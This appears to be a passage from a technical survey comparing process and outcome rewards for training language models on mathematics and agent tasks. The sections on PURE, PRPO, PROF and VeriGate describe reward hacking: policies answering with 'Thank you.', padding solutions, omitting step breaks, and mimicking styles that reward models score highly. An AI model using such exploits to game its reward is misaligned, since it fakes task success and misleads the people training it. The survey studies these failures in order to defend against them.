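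Cheng and colleagues saw a related failure in real training. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One sampled solution had three planning steps followed by six solving steps with several mistakes. With summed scores, the planning steps got credits between +0.82 and +2.54, while all six solving steps got negative credit. Two of those six had scored well with the PRM but got negative credit because of later mistakes. The policy learned to plan without solving. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, it described seven steps for simplifying it and calculated nothing.

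Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share its score, since they led to it, and later steps get nothing. In practice, the program first rescales the scores so that low ones count for much more, and then adds them up as before:

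$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With $T = 0.1$, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step.

Suppose the PRM gives each sound line +1 and each wrong line −1. The first line of A then has a return of 1 whether A has three lines or six, so splitting A into more lines does not raise the return. Solution B wrongly cancels the sixes in 16/64. That line and the one before it have returns of −1, and the last line has a return of 0. Solution C goes wrong only in its last line, but all three of its lines have returns of −1. PURE therefore penalizes B's fallacy, but it treats C's sound lines no better than an outcome reward does.

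With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when Cheng and colleagues added outcome rewards. By step 80, the model's average score had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With PURE, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Outcome rewards only | PURE, PRM only | PURE, with outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems |
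|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC 2023, a test of 40 problems that the model answered once each. Without this test, the combined method's lead over outcome rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.6. On the other two models, the lead stays above 3 points. PURE also matched the outcome-only run's MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

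All these figures come from each run's best checkpoint. This matters most for the PRM-only runs because they later failed, and someone training without an answer key would not have known when to stop.

The baseline can also distort the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average score per step of the other solutions once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. The program split solutions into steps at blank lines, and the policy learned to write its whole solution without one, which left the PRM a single huge step to score. Calculating the baseline per token fixed this.

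### Stopping before a mistake

PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM's rewards kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

One explanation is that most PRMs score each step from the problem and the text so far, without seeing what comes next. A response that consists only of a polite sentence contains no error, so it gets a high score even though the solution is missing. Using the lowest step score as the reward for the whole response probably strengthens this incentive, because each further step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

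The same thing happened when Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM that looks for the first error, a solution's reward was its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

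*PRPO* offers an explanation that does not depend on taking the minimum. Suppose each token gets credit only for the score of its own segment. If the first $t^*$ tokens of a solution have an average advantage of $-a$ and the next token has an advantage of $+b$, the probability of writing this whole beginning changes roughly in proportion to

$$b - a\,t^{*}$$

Twenty tokens at −0.1 outweigh a single token at +1, so the policy becomes less likely to reach the good token. If a necessary opening scores slightly below average, the policy can therefore lose everything that follows from it.

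The argument assumes that updates for different tokens do not interfere, and according to the paper, its proof is incomplete. The argument also shows only that this particular beginning becomes rarer, and the policy could replace it with a better beginning instead of a shorter one. But in the paper's experiment, the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRM scores alone did shrink, and finally became short meaningless strings.

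PRPO's remedy is to shift all the step advantages of a solution by its outcome advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - 0.5}{0.289} + \big(R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big)$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the PRM's score for the segment that contains token $t$, and $R_i$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for long solutions. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the bakery group, the mean outcome is 0. If the PRM gives sound lines 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, every line of A gets +2.38. In B, the fallacy gets −0.38 and the other two lines get +2.38. C's first two lines get +0.38 and its last gets −2.38.

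The shift vanishes when every answer in a group is wrong. An empty phrase with a score of 0.9 would then get +1.38 and a substantive but mistaken line −1.38, so the policy would still have an incentive to write empty phrases. This may matter little on MATH, where the policy solves many problems, but it could matter a great deal on harder problems.

The fixed constants were essential. In a second run, PRPO used the mean and standard deviation of the current group's PRM scores instead. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped to almost zero from the sixth epoch, even though the outcome shift was still in place. This is probably because scores become more similar as the policy improves. If most steps score about 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a good step with a score of 0.95 gets −4, compared with +1.56 under the fixed constants.

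On MATH500, PRPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 64.4%, compared with 61.2% for GRPO, a difference of 16 problems out of 500. PURE reached 64.2% in the same comparison, and adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward reached 64.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from using a PRM at all.

PRPO's accuracy also depends heavily on where it cuts the solution. It cuts at up to five tokens where the policy was especially uncertain. Cutting into equal lengths lowered accuracy to 29.8%, and cutting at random lowered it to 2.4%, both below the 49.8% that the untrained model scored with four worked examples in its prompt. The PRPO paper suggests that badly placed cuts put sound and faulty reasoning into the same segment, so they share one score. The PRM may also score text that breaks off mid-sentence unreliably, since it learned from complete steps.

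### Padding an average

Averaging the step scores removes the reward for splitting a flawless solution into more steps, but a flawed solution can still gain from extra text. Solution C has line scores of 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.67. Adding three restatements of the problem, each scoring 1, would raise the average to 0.83 without correcting the answer. If no answer in the group were correct, GRPO would still divide by the standard deviation, turning that small difference into a full-sized advantage.

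In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the sum of the outcome reward and the average PRM score, a common way of combining the two. The policy's solutions grew uncontrollably longer and filled with wordy, repetitive steps, and its choice of words became almost deterministic. It ended up less accurate than a policy trained on outcome rewards alone.

Their alternative, PROF, never adds the PRM's score to the reward. For each problem, the policy writes eight solutions, and a filter keeps four of them for a GRPO update with outcome rewards. The filter works in three stages:

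1. It separates solutions with correct answers from those with wrong answers.
2. It decides how many of each to keep, as close to two and two as the samples allow.
3. Among the correct solutions, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among the wrong ones, it either picks at random (PROF-POS) or keeps those with the lowest scores (PROF-BOTH).

If the samples for the bakery problem include several like A and several like B, and the PRM recognizes the fallacy, the filter would keep the ones like A. B then gets neither a reward nor a penalty. A wrong answer can never earn a positive advantage, however well the PRM rates its steps. The filter also marks down solutions with only one step or with 30 or more, to discourage putting all the reasoning in one step or padding the solution with extra ones.

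| Model | GRPO | Average PRM score added to the reward | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

These are averages over five benchmarks with 16 answers per problem. PROF-BOTH did worse than GRPO on the Llama model, whose solutions are probably less like the training data of a PRM built on Qwen. PROF-POS relies less on the PRM and improved all three models. It also worked with a much smaller PRM, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.0% in that setup.

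In the table, PROF sampled twice as many solutions as GRPO, so Ye and colleagues also compared the two at similar compute. They counted one unit for generating a solution, three for training on it and one for scoring it with the PRM. GRPO uses 64 units per problem when it generates 16 solutions and trains on all of them. PROF uses 56 when it generates 16 and trains on the 8 it keeps. PROF was still ahead by almost 2%, with an especially large lead on problems that the original model never solved. The formula is rough because generating a solution token by token usually takes much longer than reading one, but both methods generate the same number here.

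The effect on reasoning was smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. A Claude model judged that 26% of the original 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. Dropping the half of the correct answers with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, but dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. After training with GRPO, 8% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 6% after training with PROF.

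The policy can also learn to exploit filtering. When Ye and colleagues kept four solutions out of 8, 12 or 16, accuracy first rose with the number of samples and then fell. With more candidates, the solutions kept are increasingly those the PRM happens to score highly, so filtering starts to act like a direct reward. With PROF-POS, accuracy fell only beyond 12 samples.

### Copying the style of good solutions

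A policy can also raise its PRM scores without changing how many steps it writes. In a second run, Tiwari and colleagues used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success, and rewarded each solution with the score of its last step. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 4%.

In a test of what the policy had learned, a language model rephrased the policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

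The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. Some of it may be mathematical content that the PRM scores highly but that doesn't help solve the problem. The 43% is uncertain too, because Tiwari and colleagues did not report how much rephrasing lowers the scores of solutions from an untrained policy in this setting. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller PRM behaves similarly, the policy learned to exploit a weakness that ordinary solutions would hardly have revealed.

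The setting also made reward hacking more likely, because a small model that almost never solves an AIME problem has little chance of raising its reward by solving problems correctly. Cheng and colleagues trained on easier problems, where PRM scores alone improved accuracy for a while.

*VeriGate* compares outcome and process rewards on ordinary mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with outcome rewards reached 71.1% on GSM8K, while a copy trained only on the product of its PRM step scores reached 31.2%. These numbers come from two models trained separately, although Gupta and Joshi list them with an arrow from the first to the second, which looks like a collapse during one run. When the product of PRM step scores determined the reward only in groups without a correct answer, the model reached 71.0%.

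With 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of reward gave almost the same result, 92.3% and 92.0%. Larger models may be harder to corrupt, but two differences in training could also explain this result. The larger model was trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters and may have kept the policy closer to where it started. It could also write 2,048 tokens per solution during training instead of 512.

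*VeriGate* also compared wrong solutions that got high PRM scores with wrong solutions that got low ones. Those with high scores were longer, had more steps and overused certain stock words. Each additional step should lower a solution's score, because the score is the product of step scores between 0 and 1. The PRM apparently scored the steps in these orderly, wordy solutions so high that the extra steps made little difference.

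### What the remedies share

Most of these methods tie the PRM to a check of the final answer, but simply adding the two rewards offers little protection. Training on summed step scores collapsed at step 25 even with outcome rewards included, and adding the average step score made policies less accurate than GRPO. *VeriGate* tried adding the outcome reward to every step score with four weights and found no consistent improvement. PROF and *VeriGate*'s method protect the outcome reward better by limiting how the PRM is used. PROF uses it to choose among solutions, and *VeriGate* uses it only when the group contains no correct answer.

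Even a strict answer check can still accept bad solutions. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with outcome rewards and PURE, but doubled the weight of the step scores. At training step 361, some solutions became very long and repetitive, but the checker accepted them because their final answers were correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating such solutions as wrong helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

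A second common element is a limit on how much reward a solution can gain from extra text. PURE limits the return to the worst step's score, and PROF rewards only the answer. Progress rewards have a similar limit because they add up to the outcome minus the starting value. These limits remove the incentive to split steps or pad solutions, but they do not discourage empty answers. When PURE and the experiment with the Qwen PRM used the minimum step score without an answer check, both policies ended up writing almost nothing.

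The third element is to keep training the reward model as the policy changes, which PRIME does. PURE, PRPO, PROF and *VeriGate* use a frozen PRM, although three of the four papers name joint training as a next step. A reward model that learns from current samples should soon stop giving "Thank you." a high score, because solutions consisting only of that phrase always fail the answer check. Ye and colleagues object that joint training has so far relied on step scores learned indirectly from outcomes, which are less accurate. These scores would also keep rewarding B's fallacy, because it leads to the right answer. Updating a PRM like that of Lightman and colleagues would require people to label new solutions throughout training.

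Evidence for any of these defenses is still limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each covered one task or a few models.

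## Do step rewards beat outcome rewards at equal cost?

Step rewards take extra work to produce, such as sampling continuations, running a PRM or paying people to label steps. Most of the gains reported so far come from comparisons that leave out some of this work. A developer with a fixed budget could instead run more updates with plain GRPO, so a step reward is worth using only if it beats that alternative.

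### Four ways to compare two rewards

Which training method performs better can depend on whether researchers compare the methods after the same number of updates, generated tokens, or GPU hours, or by the final accuracy each one reaches.

Comparing methods per update shows whether a reward makes each update more effective, but it doesn't account for the tokens each update uses. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step, plain GRPO could make 37 updates with the tokens that the step reward uses for one.

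The number of generated tokens is an inaccurate measure of the compute that step rewards require. It includes the continuations sampled to score steps, but a token in a continuation takes less GPU time than a token the policy learns from, because an inference program generates many continuations in parallel and the policy never trains on them. It also leaves out the compute used by a PRM that scores a solution in one pass, since that PRM generates no tokens. GPU-hours include both kinds of compute, but they depend on the hardware and software.

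Final accuracy is the natural measure for a developer who has the budget to train until accuracy stops improving. A reward that only speeds up learning has no advantage by this measure, and short experiments cannot show the accuracy either method would eventually reach.

### Sampled step rewards at matched compute

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They did 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down each study's hypotheses and main comparisons before running it. Most runs trained on MATH problems with numeric answers, using eight problems per update and eight solutions per problem.

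A program cut each solution at five fixed positions, and the policy generated four continuations from each cut. The step reward was the change in success rate from one cut to the next, which was added to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in between. The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same 12.25 million tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model made 50 updates with the step reward and 584 with outcome rewards alone.

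The step reward was ahead by 1.5 percentage points after equal numbers of updates but behind by 14.3 points at equal tokens. Singh and colleagues then repeated the comparison with twelve new random seeds and with fewer continuations per cut. The last three columns show the difference in accuracy from plain GRPO, in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal GPU time |
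|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 0% | 599 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The comparison at equal time stops when the step-reward run has used up its token budget. With four continuations, this takes 0.14 GPU-hours. Plain GRPO takes 0.43 GPU-hours to use the same number of tokens because most of its time goes to updates.

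These results fit the theory that rewarding the policy's own progress mainly reduces noise. The benefit here was real but small, given that each update used nearly 12 times as many tokens. Using fewer continuations greatly reduced token use and did little harm, because random errors in the estimated success rates accounted for only about 4% of the average squared size of an update. Most of the noise came from other sources, such as which solutions the policy happened to sample.

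Singh and colleagues also tried reusing samples. In a pilot with three seeds, this raised accuracy with the four-continuation reward by 7.7 points at equal tokens but lowered accuracy with plain GRPO by 5.9 points. A larger study then allowed solutions of up to 768 tokens and gave every method as much GPU time as plain GRPO needed for its full token budget.

| Step reward | Difference from plain GRPO at equal GPU time | 95% confidence interval |
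|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| Adapted from VinePPO, four training steps per batch | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| Two continuations per cut, also used for training | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

None of the four versions did better than plain GRPO, but the gap was much smaller than the headline figure of 14.3 points. The version with one continuation needed about 25% more time to match plain GRPO's result. Training on the continuations did worst because the extra updates took up 78% of its training time.

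A learned critic avoids the need for continuations. Singh and colleagues used a linear model that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations. At equal tokens, crediting each segment with the change in predicted success gave accuracy 0.4 points below plain GRPO, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the critic only as a baseline for the final reward gave accuracy 0.7 points above plain GRPO. Fitting the critic increased training time by nearly a quarter, and at equal training time the segment-credit version was 1.2 points below plain GRPO and the baseline version was 0.7 points below.

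### Why a gradient test was misleading

Before a full training run, a researcher can check whether a step reward moves the parameters in a useful direction. The test compares the update $u$ that the reward produces on a fixed batch of solutions with a separate estimate $\hat h$ of the direction in which accuracy rises fastest. Singh and colleagues measured the part of the update that no reweighting of whole solutions could produce. For the four-continuation reward, this part had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the corresponding part of $\hat h$, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two control rewards scored about zero.

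The high similarity did not predict higher accuracy. In separate runs with a higher learning rate, weighting the step reward heavily lowered accuracy by 12.4 points relative to plain GRPO, even after equal numbers of updates. The similarity stayed above 0.96 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy drifted about 30 times as far from the original model as in runs with a small weight, so it may have over-optimized the step reward.

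A second test also takes noise into account:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\langle u, \hat h\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}$$

The numerator is large if the update usually points the right way, and the denominator is large if updates are noisy. By this measure, the four-continuation reward was 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The test ranked the three sampled rewards correctly at equal tokens. But when Singh and colleagues used it to predict accuracy, its predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for every reward they checked, including the critics. Real gains are often no larger than this error, so it can hide them entirely. The test describes one small step from the starting policy, while training takes hundreds of steps with a different optimizer as the policy changes.

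### Spending the budget on better problems

Choosing which problems to train on was a better use of compute than scoring steps, although the gains were small. In each round, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate problems and predicted the policy's chance of solving each one, without generating any text. They trained on the six whose predicted chance was closest to 50%, plus two random ones. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same amount of time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The other four models showed no significant gain on the main set of problems.

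*DAPO*'s filter lowered scores by 1.8 points at equal tokens on two small Qwen models, because the solutions it discards count toward the budget. The original *DAPO* experiments found a large gain from the filter, but they compared results per training step, which doesn't account for the tokens in discarded solutions.

The selection method increased the share of groups with both right and wrong answers on every model, but it raised accuracy on only some. It helped mainly when the policy was likely to fail most of the candidate problems, so that choosing those it would solve about half the time meant choosing easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six later tests. The gain came mostly from faster early learning. On Qwen3-0.6B, it shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training ran twice as long, and doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO worked just as well.

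### What the study leaves open

The models were small and the solutions were short. The 380-token limit in the main comparison cut off 73% of the initial solutions, so the policy partly learned to finish within the limit. A current reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens per problem. With outcome rewards, one result is then spread over far more steps, but continuations also get much longer, so it is hard to say which method would gain. Singh and colleagues also adapted published methods to their own training program and did not reproduce them exactly.

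The matched-compute runs also didn't include a PRM trained in advance, which takes much less compute to run. By the rough accounting that Ye and colleagues used for PROF, scoring every solution raises the compute per update from four units to five, so the PRM only has to make updates 25% more useful to make up for this. Building the PRM takes more compute than running it. SCAN's relatively efficient method of labelling training data took 375 GPU-hours, enough for about 870 of the plain GRPO runs in the first table if the GPUs were comparable. That would be far too much for one small experiment but could be negligible for a large developer that uses the same PRM many times.

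Other step-reward methods report large savings, but they measure different things.

| Method | Reported advantage | Measured in | Main cost left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Same training reward in 40% of the steps | Training steps | Running and training a second language model |
| Process advantage verifiers | Same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth as many samples | Solutions sampled during reinforcement learning | About 6 million continuations for training the verifier |
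| PURE | Same accuracy in about 30% of the steps | Training steps | Human step labels and PRM scoring |
| VinePPO | PPO's best accuracy up to 3 times sooner | Elapsed time | None, but the baseline for this figure is PPO |
| PROF | Almost 2 points higher accuracy | A rough count of computing units | Training the PRM |
| DM-PRM | 90.0% success on ALFWorld instead of 66.3% | Success after training | Fees for the decision model, about 4 cents per 1,000 steps |

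VinePPO's claim is the hardest to reconcile with the matched-compute results, because it accounts for time and the method also outperformed GRPO. The original method used nine continuations at every reasoning step, started from models already fine-tuned on the task, and penalized drift. The adapted version had none of these features but still came within about a point of plain GRPO. Both results could be right for their own settings.

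### Two reports of failure

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with GRPO and rewards that a program could check. The report lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM makes reward hacking likely, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the system. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

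The report gives no numbers for these attempts, so outsiders cannot tell how good the PRM was or how much compute it used. Automatic labels have improved since then, and PURE and PROF use a PRM in ways that are harder to exploit. The objection about compute remains, because hardly anyone has compared a PRM with plain GRPO at equal GPU time.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a second negative result in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of artificial puzzle. One kind gives the price differences between dishes at two restaurants and asks for the price of one dish. In half of these puzzles, a missing link makes the price impossible to work out, so the right answer is "Unknown". With outcome rewards, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time.

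Liu, Dhole and colleagues got no useful signal from process rewards on any model or either kind of puzzle, although the problem seems well suited to them because a program can check each intermediate price. They split solutions into steps at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. They took step scores from a language model judge, from matching intermediate values, or from the policy's uncertainty, and combined them with the outcome reward in several ways. They also report that a plausible step reward for one kind of puzzle did not suit the other.

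This is discouraging, but the evidence is limited. The paper describes these attempts in a short appendix without scores or training curves, so the poor results could be due to the rewards, the way the program turned them into credit, or the training settings. Adding one correct reference solution to every group worked much better. On the price puzzles, it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 99.3%, though the other two models reached only 61% and 66%.

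### Do tasks with many turns favor step rewards?

Step rewards have more to offer when an agent may take dozens of actions before it learns whether it succeeded, but they are also harder to produce. Zhang argues that PRM methods for mathematics do not transfer directly to agents, because nobody can judge a search query before seeing its results. DM-PRM avoids part of this problem by scoring the actions after the episode.

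Agents can also provide step scores at little extra cost when several attempts uncover the same information. The search agent in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* writes the facts it finds into a list. A program groups facts with the same meaning across all attempts at a question. If $N$ attempts found a fact and $S$ of them answered correctly, the fact's utility is

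$$\frac{S+\varepsilon}{N+2\varepsilon} - \text{the group's success rate}$$

where $\varepsilon$ keeps small samples from producing extreme values. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and both of them, plus one failed attempt, found the same fact. With $\varepsilon = 1$, its utility is $0.6 - 0.25 = 0.35$. The step that records the fact and the search that found it share the credit. No continuations or outside reward model are needed, but a fact can earn credit merely because successful attempts happened to find it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent answered 51.2% of questions correctly on average over seven benchmarks, 3.2 points more than the best alternative. Some of this gain may come from the list of facts itself, which also replaces the agent's long history of search results.

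#### Sampling only where it matters

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute used for continuations by sampling them at only two points. Its method, ProVer, works on groups in which one to three of eight attempts succeed. A language model judge compares the shortest successful attempt with the failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have determined the outcome. ProVer then restores the environment to its state just before these turns and samples eight continuations, and does the same for the state just after them. If the success rate is higher after the turns than before, the tokens in these turns get the difference as a bonus on top of their GRPO advantage.

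The judge therefore only selects which steps to examine, and the credit comes from the policy's own results. The table shows average success on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| The judge's scores used directly as credit (CriticSearch) | 54.3% | 62.3% |
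| ProVer with randomly chosen turns | – | 59.7% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Choosing turns at random did no better than GRPO, so the choice of turns was essential. On the search questions, the success rate rose after 62.5% of the segments chosen by the judge and 19.5% of those chosen at random. For the larger model, ProVer generated 2.4 to 16.8% more tokens than GRPO, depending on the task, and the judge cost 4 to 11 cents per update.

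The control with extra attempts is useful, and it even gives GRPO more tokens than ProVer, since a complete attempt is longer than a continuation from the middle of one. But it uses the extra attempts to make groups larger, and still makes the same 100 updates. Singh and colleagues use a tougher test, in which plain GRPO makes more updates. A ProVer update took about 10% longer than a GRPO update on ALFWorld and about 60% longer on the search questions, so GRPO could have made about 60% more updates on the search questions in the same time. The reported variation also comes from repeated evaluations of the same model, so it doesn't measure how much results would differ between training runs.

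Keeping only positive estimates also introduces a bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the chosen turns have no effect and the policy succeeds half the time from either point. With eight continuations each, chance alone produces an average bonus of about 0.1. The GRPO advantage of a success in a group with two successes is 0.75, so the bias is small by comparison, but it systematically favors the turns the judge selects.

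#### Exact checks of every move

In some tasks a program can work out the best next move from any position. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three such puzzles. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search program finds the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, the program knows the solution and prefers the cells that are easiest to deduce. In Minesweeper, it calculates the probability of a mine in each cell from the visible numbers. A move earns 1 if the program would also choose it, 0 if it is legal but not among the best, and −1 if it is invalid. (Filling in a wrong number in Sudoku also earns −1.)

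At each position the policy proposes four moves, and each move's credit is its reward minus the average reward of the four. The game continues with one of the highest-scoring moves. Because all four proposals start from the same position, luck later in the game adds no noise to their credit. The policy also trains on positions it would rarely reach on its own.

| Share of games solved | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
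|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| VinePPO | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Verifiable process rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The checking program itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

These are the largest gains from any step reward compared here, and differences in sampling probably explain little of them. Both GRPO and the new method generate 256 responses for the first move of each update. After that, the total number of responses depends on how long the games last, and Yuan and colleagues did not match the totals across methods.

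The comparison still favors step rewards, because the checking program already encodes how to play. A developer with such a program could also train the model to copy its moves, which Yuan and colleagues did not test. Exact checkers like this are also limited to one task. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by expressing checks for open-ended agent tasks in a single formal language.

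Yuan and colleagues also flipped step labels at a known rate during training, a test that is missing for PRMs in mathematics. When they swapped the rewards of 1 and 0 for 20% of legal moves, success on Sokoban fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, and at 40% it was 16.8%. Random flips should mainly weaken the signal, but here they also affected which move the game continued with. It is probably chance that the higher rate did no more harm, since the spread between evaluations was over 3 points.

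No program can determine the best action in τ²-bench's customer service tasks, so Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to suggest actions in each situation the policy reached. They rewarded the policy for matching those suggestions. Success on held-out airline tasks rose to 46.4%, compared with 34.8% for GRPO, and on retail tasks to 55.3%, compared with 43.4%. This method can reward looking up an order if the stronger model suggests it, whereas the database checks of Zhou and colleagues could not reward lookups. But GRPO was trained without the stronger model, so the gain combines better credit assignment with outside knowledge.

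### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation takes this idea further. The policy, here called the student, writes a solution, and a stronger teacher model reads it and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The credit for token $y_t$ is

$$c_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. A token gets positive credit if the teacher finds it more likely than the student does. Averaged over the student's own choices, $-c_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher, a measure of how much their predictions differ. It reaches zero only when the two agree.

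In bakery solution C, suppose that after "1/4 is" the student writes "25%" with probability 0.7 and "40%" with probability 0.3, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001. The correct answer then gets a credit of +0.35 and the wrong one gets −5.7. The student learns which token was wrong from a single solution, without needing a group or the right answer. The teacher would also penalize striking out the sixes in solution B if it would hardly ever do so itself.

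The distillation formula has the same form as PRIME's token reward, but PRIME has to use outcomes to learn which tokens are good, while the teacher already has the skill. Unlike a PRM's score, the teacher's score measures only whether the teacher would have written the same thing, so it can penalize a correct but unusual method and reward a mistake the teacher would also make.

This limits what the student can learn, but it also limits reward hacking. A student cannot gain credit by adding steps, because its average credit per token is never above zero. An empty reply like the "Thank you." that PURE's PRM rewarded would score badly, since the teacher would rarely give that answer to a mathematics problem.

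Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report (2025) compares the GPU time used by this method and by reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on text generated by larger models.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
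| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on both tests and used a tenth of the GPU time. This is the strongest published case for a dense signal at equal or lower GPU time, but the figure excludes the GPU time used to train the teacher. Qwen's largest models learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning with checked answers, and a developer without a stronger model to use as a teacher would have to do that training first.

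Other developers use distillation to combine several specialists. For MiMo-V2-Flash (2025), Xiaomi trained separate teachers for different fields, many of them with reinforcement learning, and then trained one student on token-level scores from all of them. DeepSeek similarly trained specialists with GRPO for its V4 models (2026) and then merged them through on-policy distillation. In these recipes, models still learn new skills from outcome rewards, and the dense signal transfers those skills to another model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about how they reward reasoning to show whether they use PRMs, distillation or something else.
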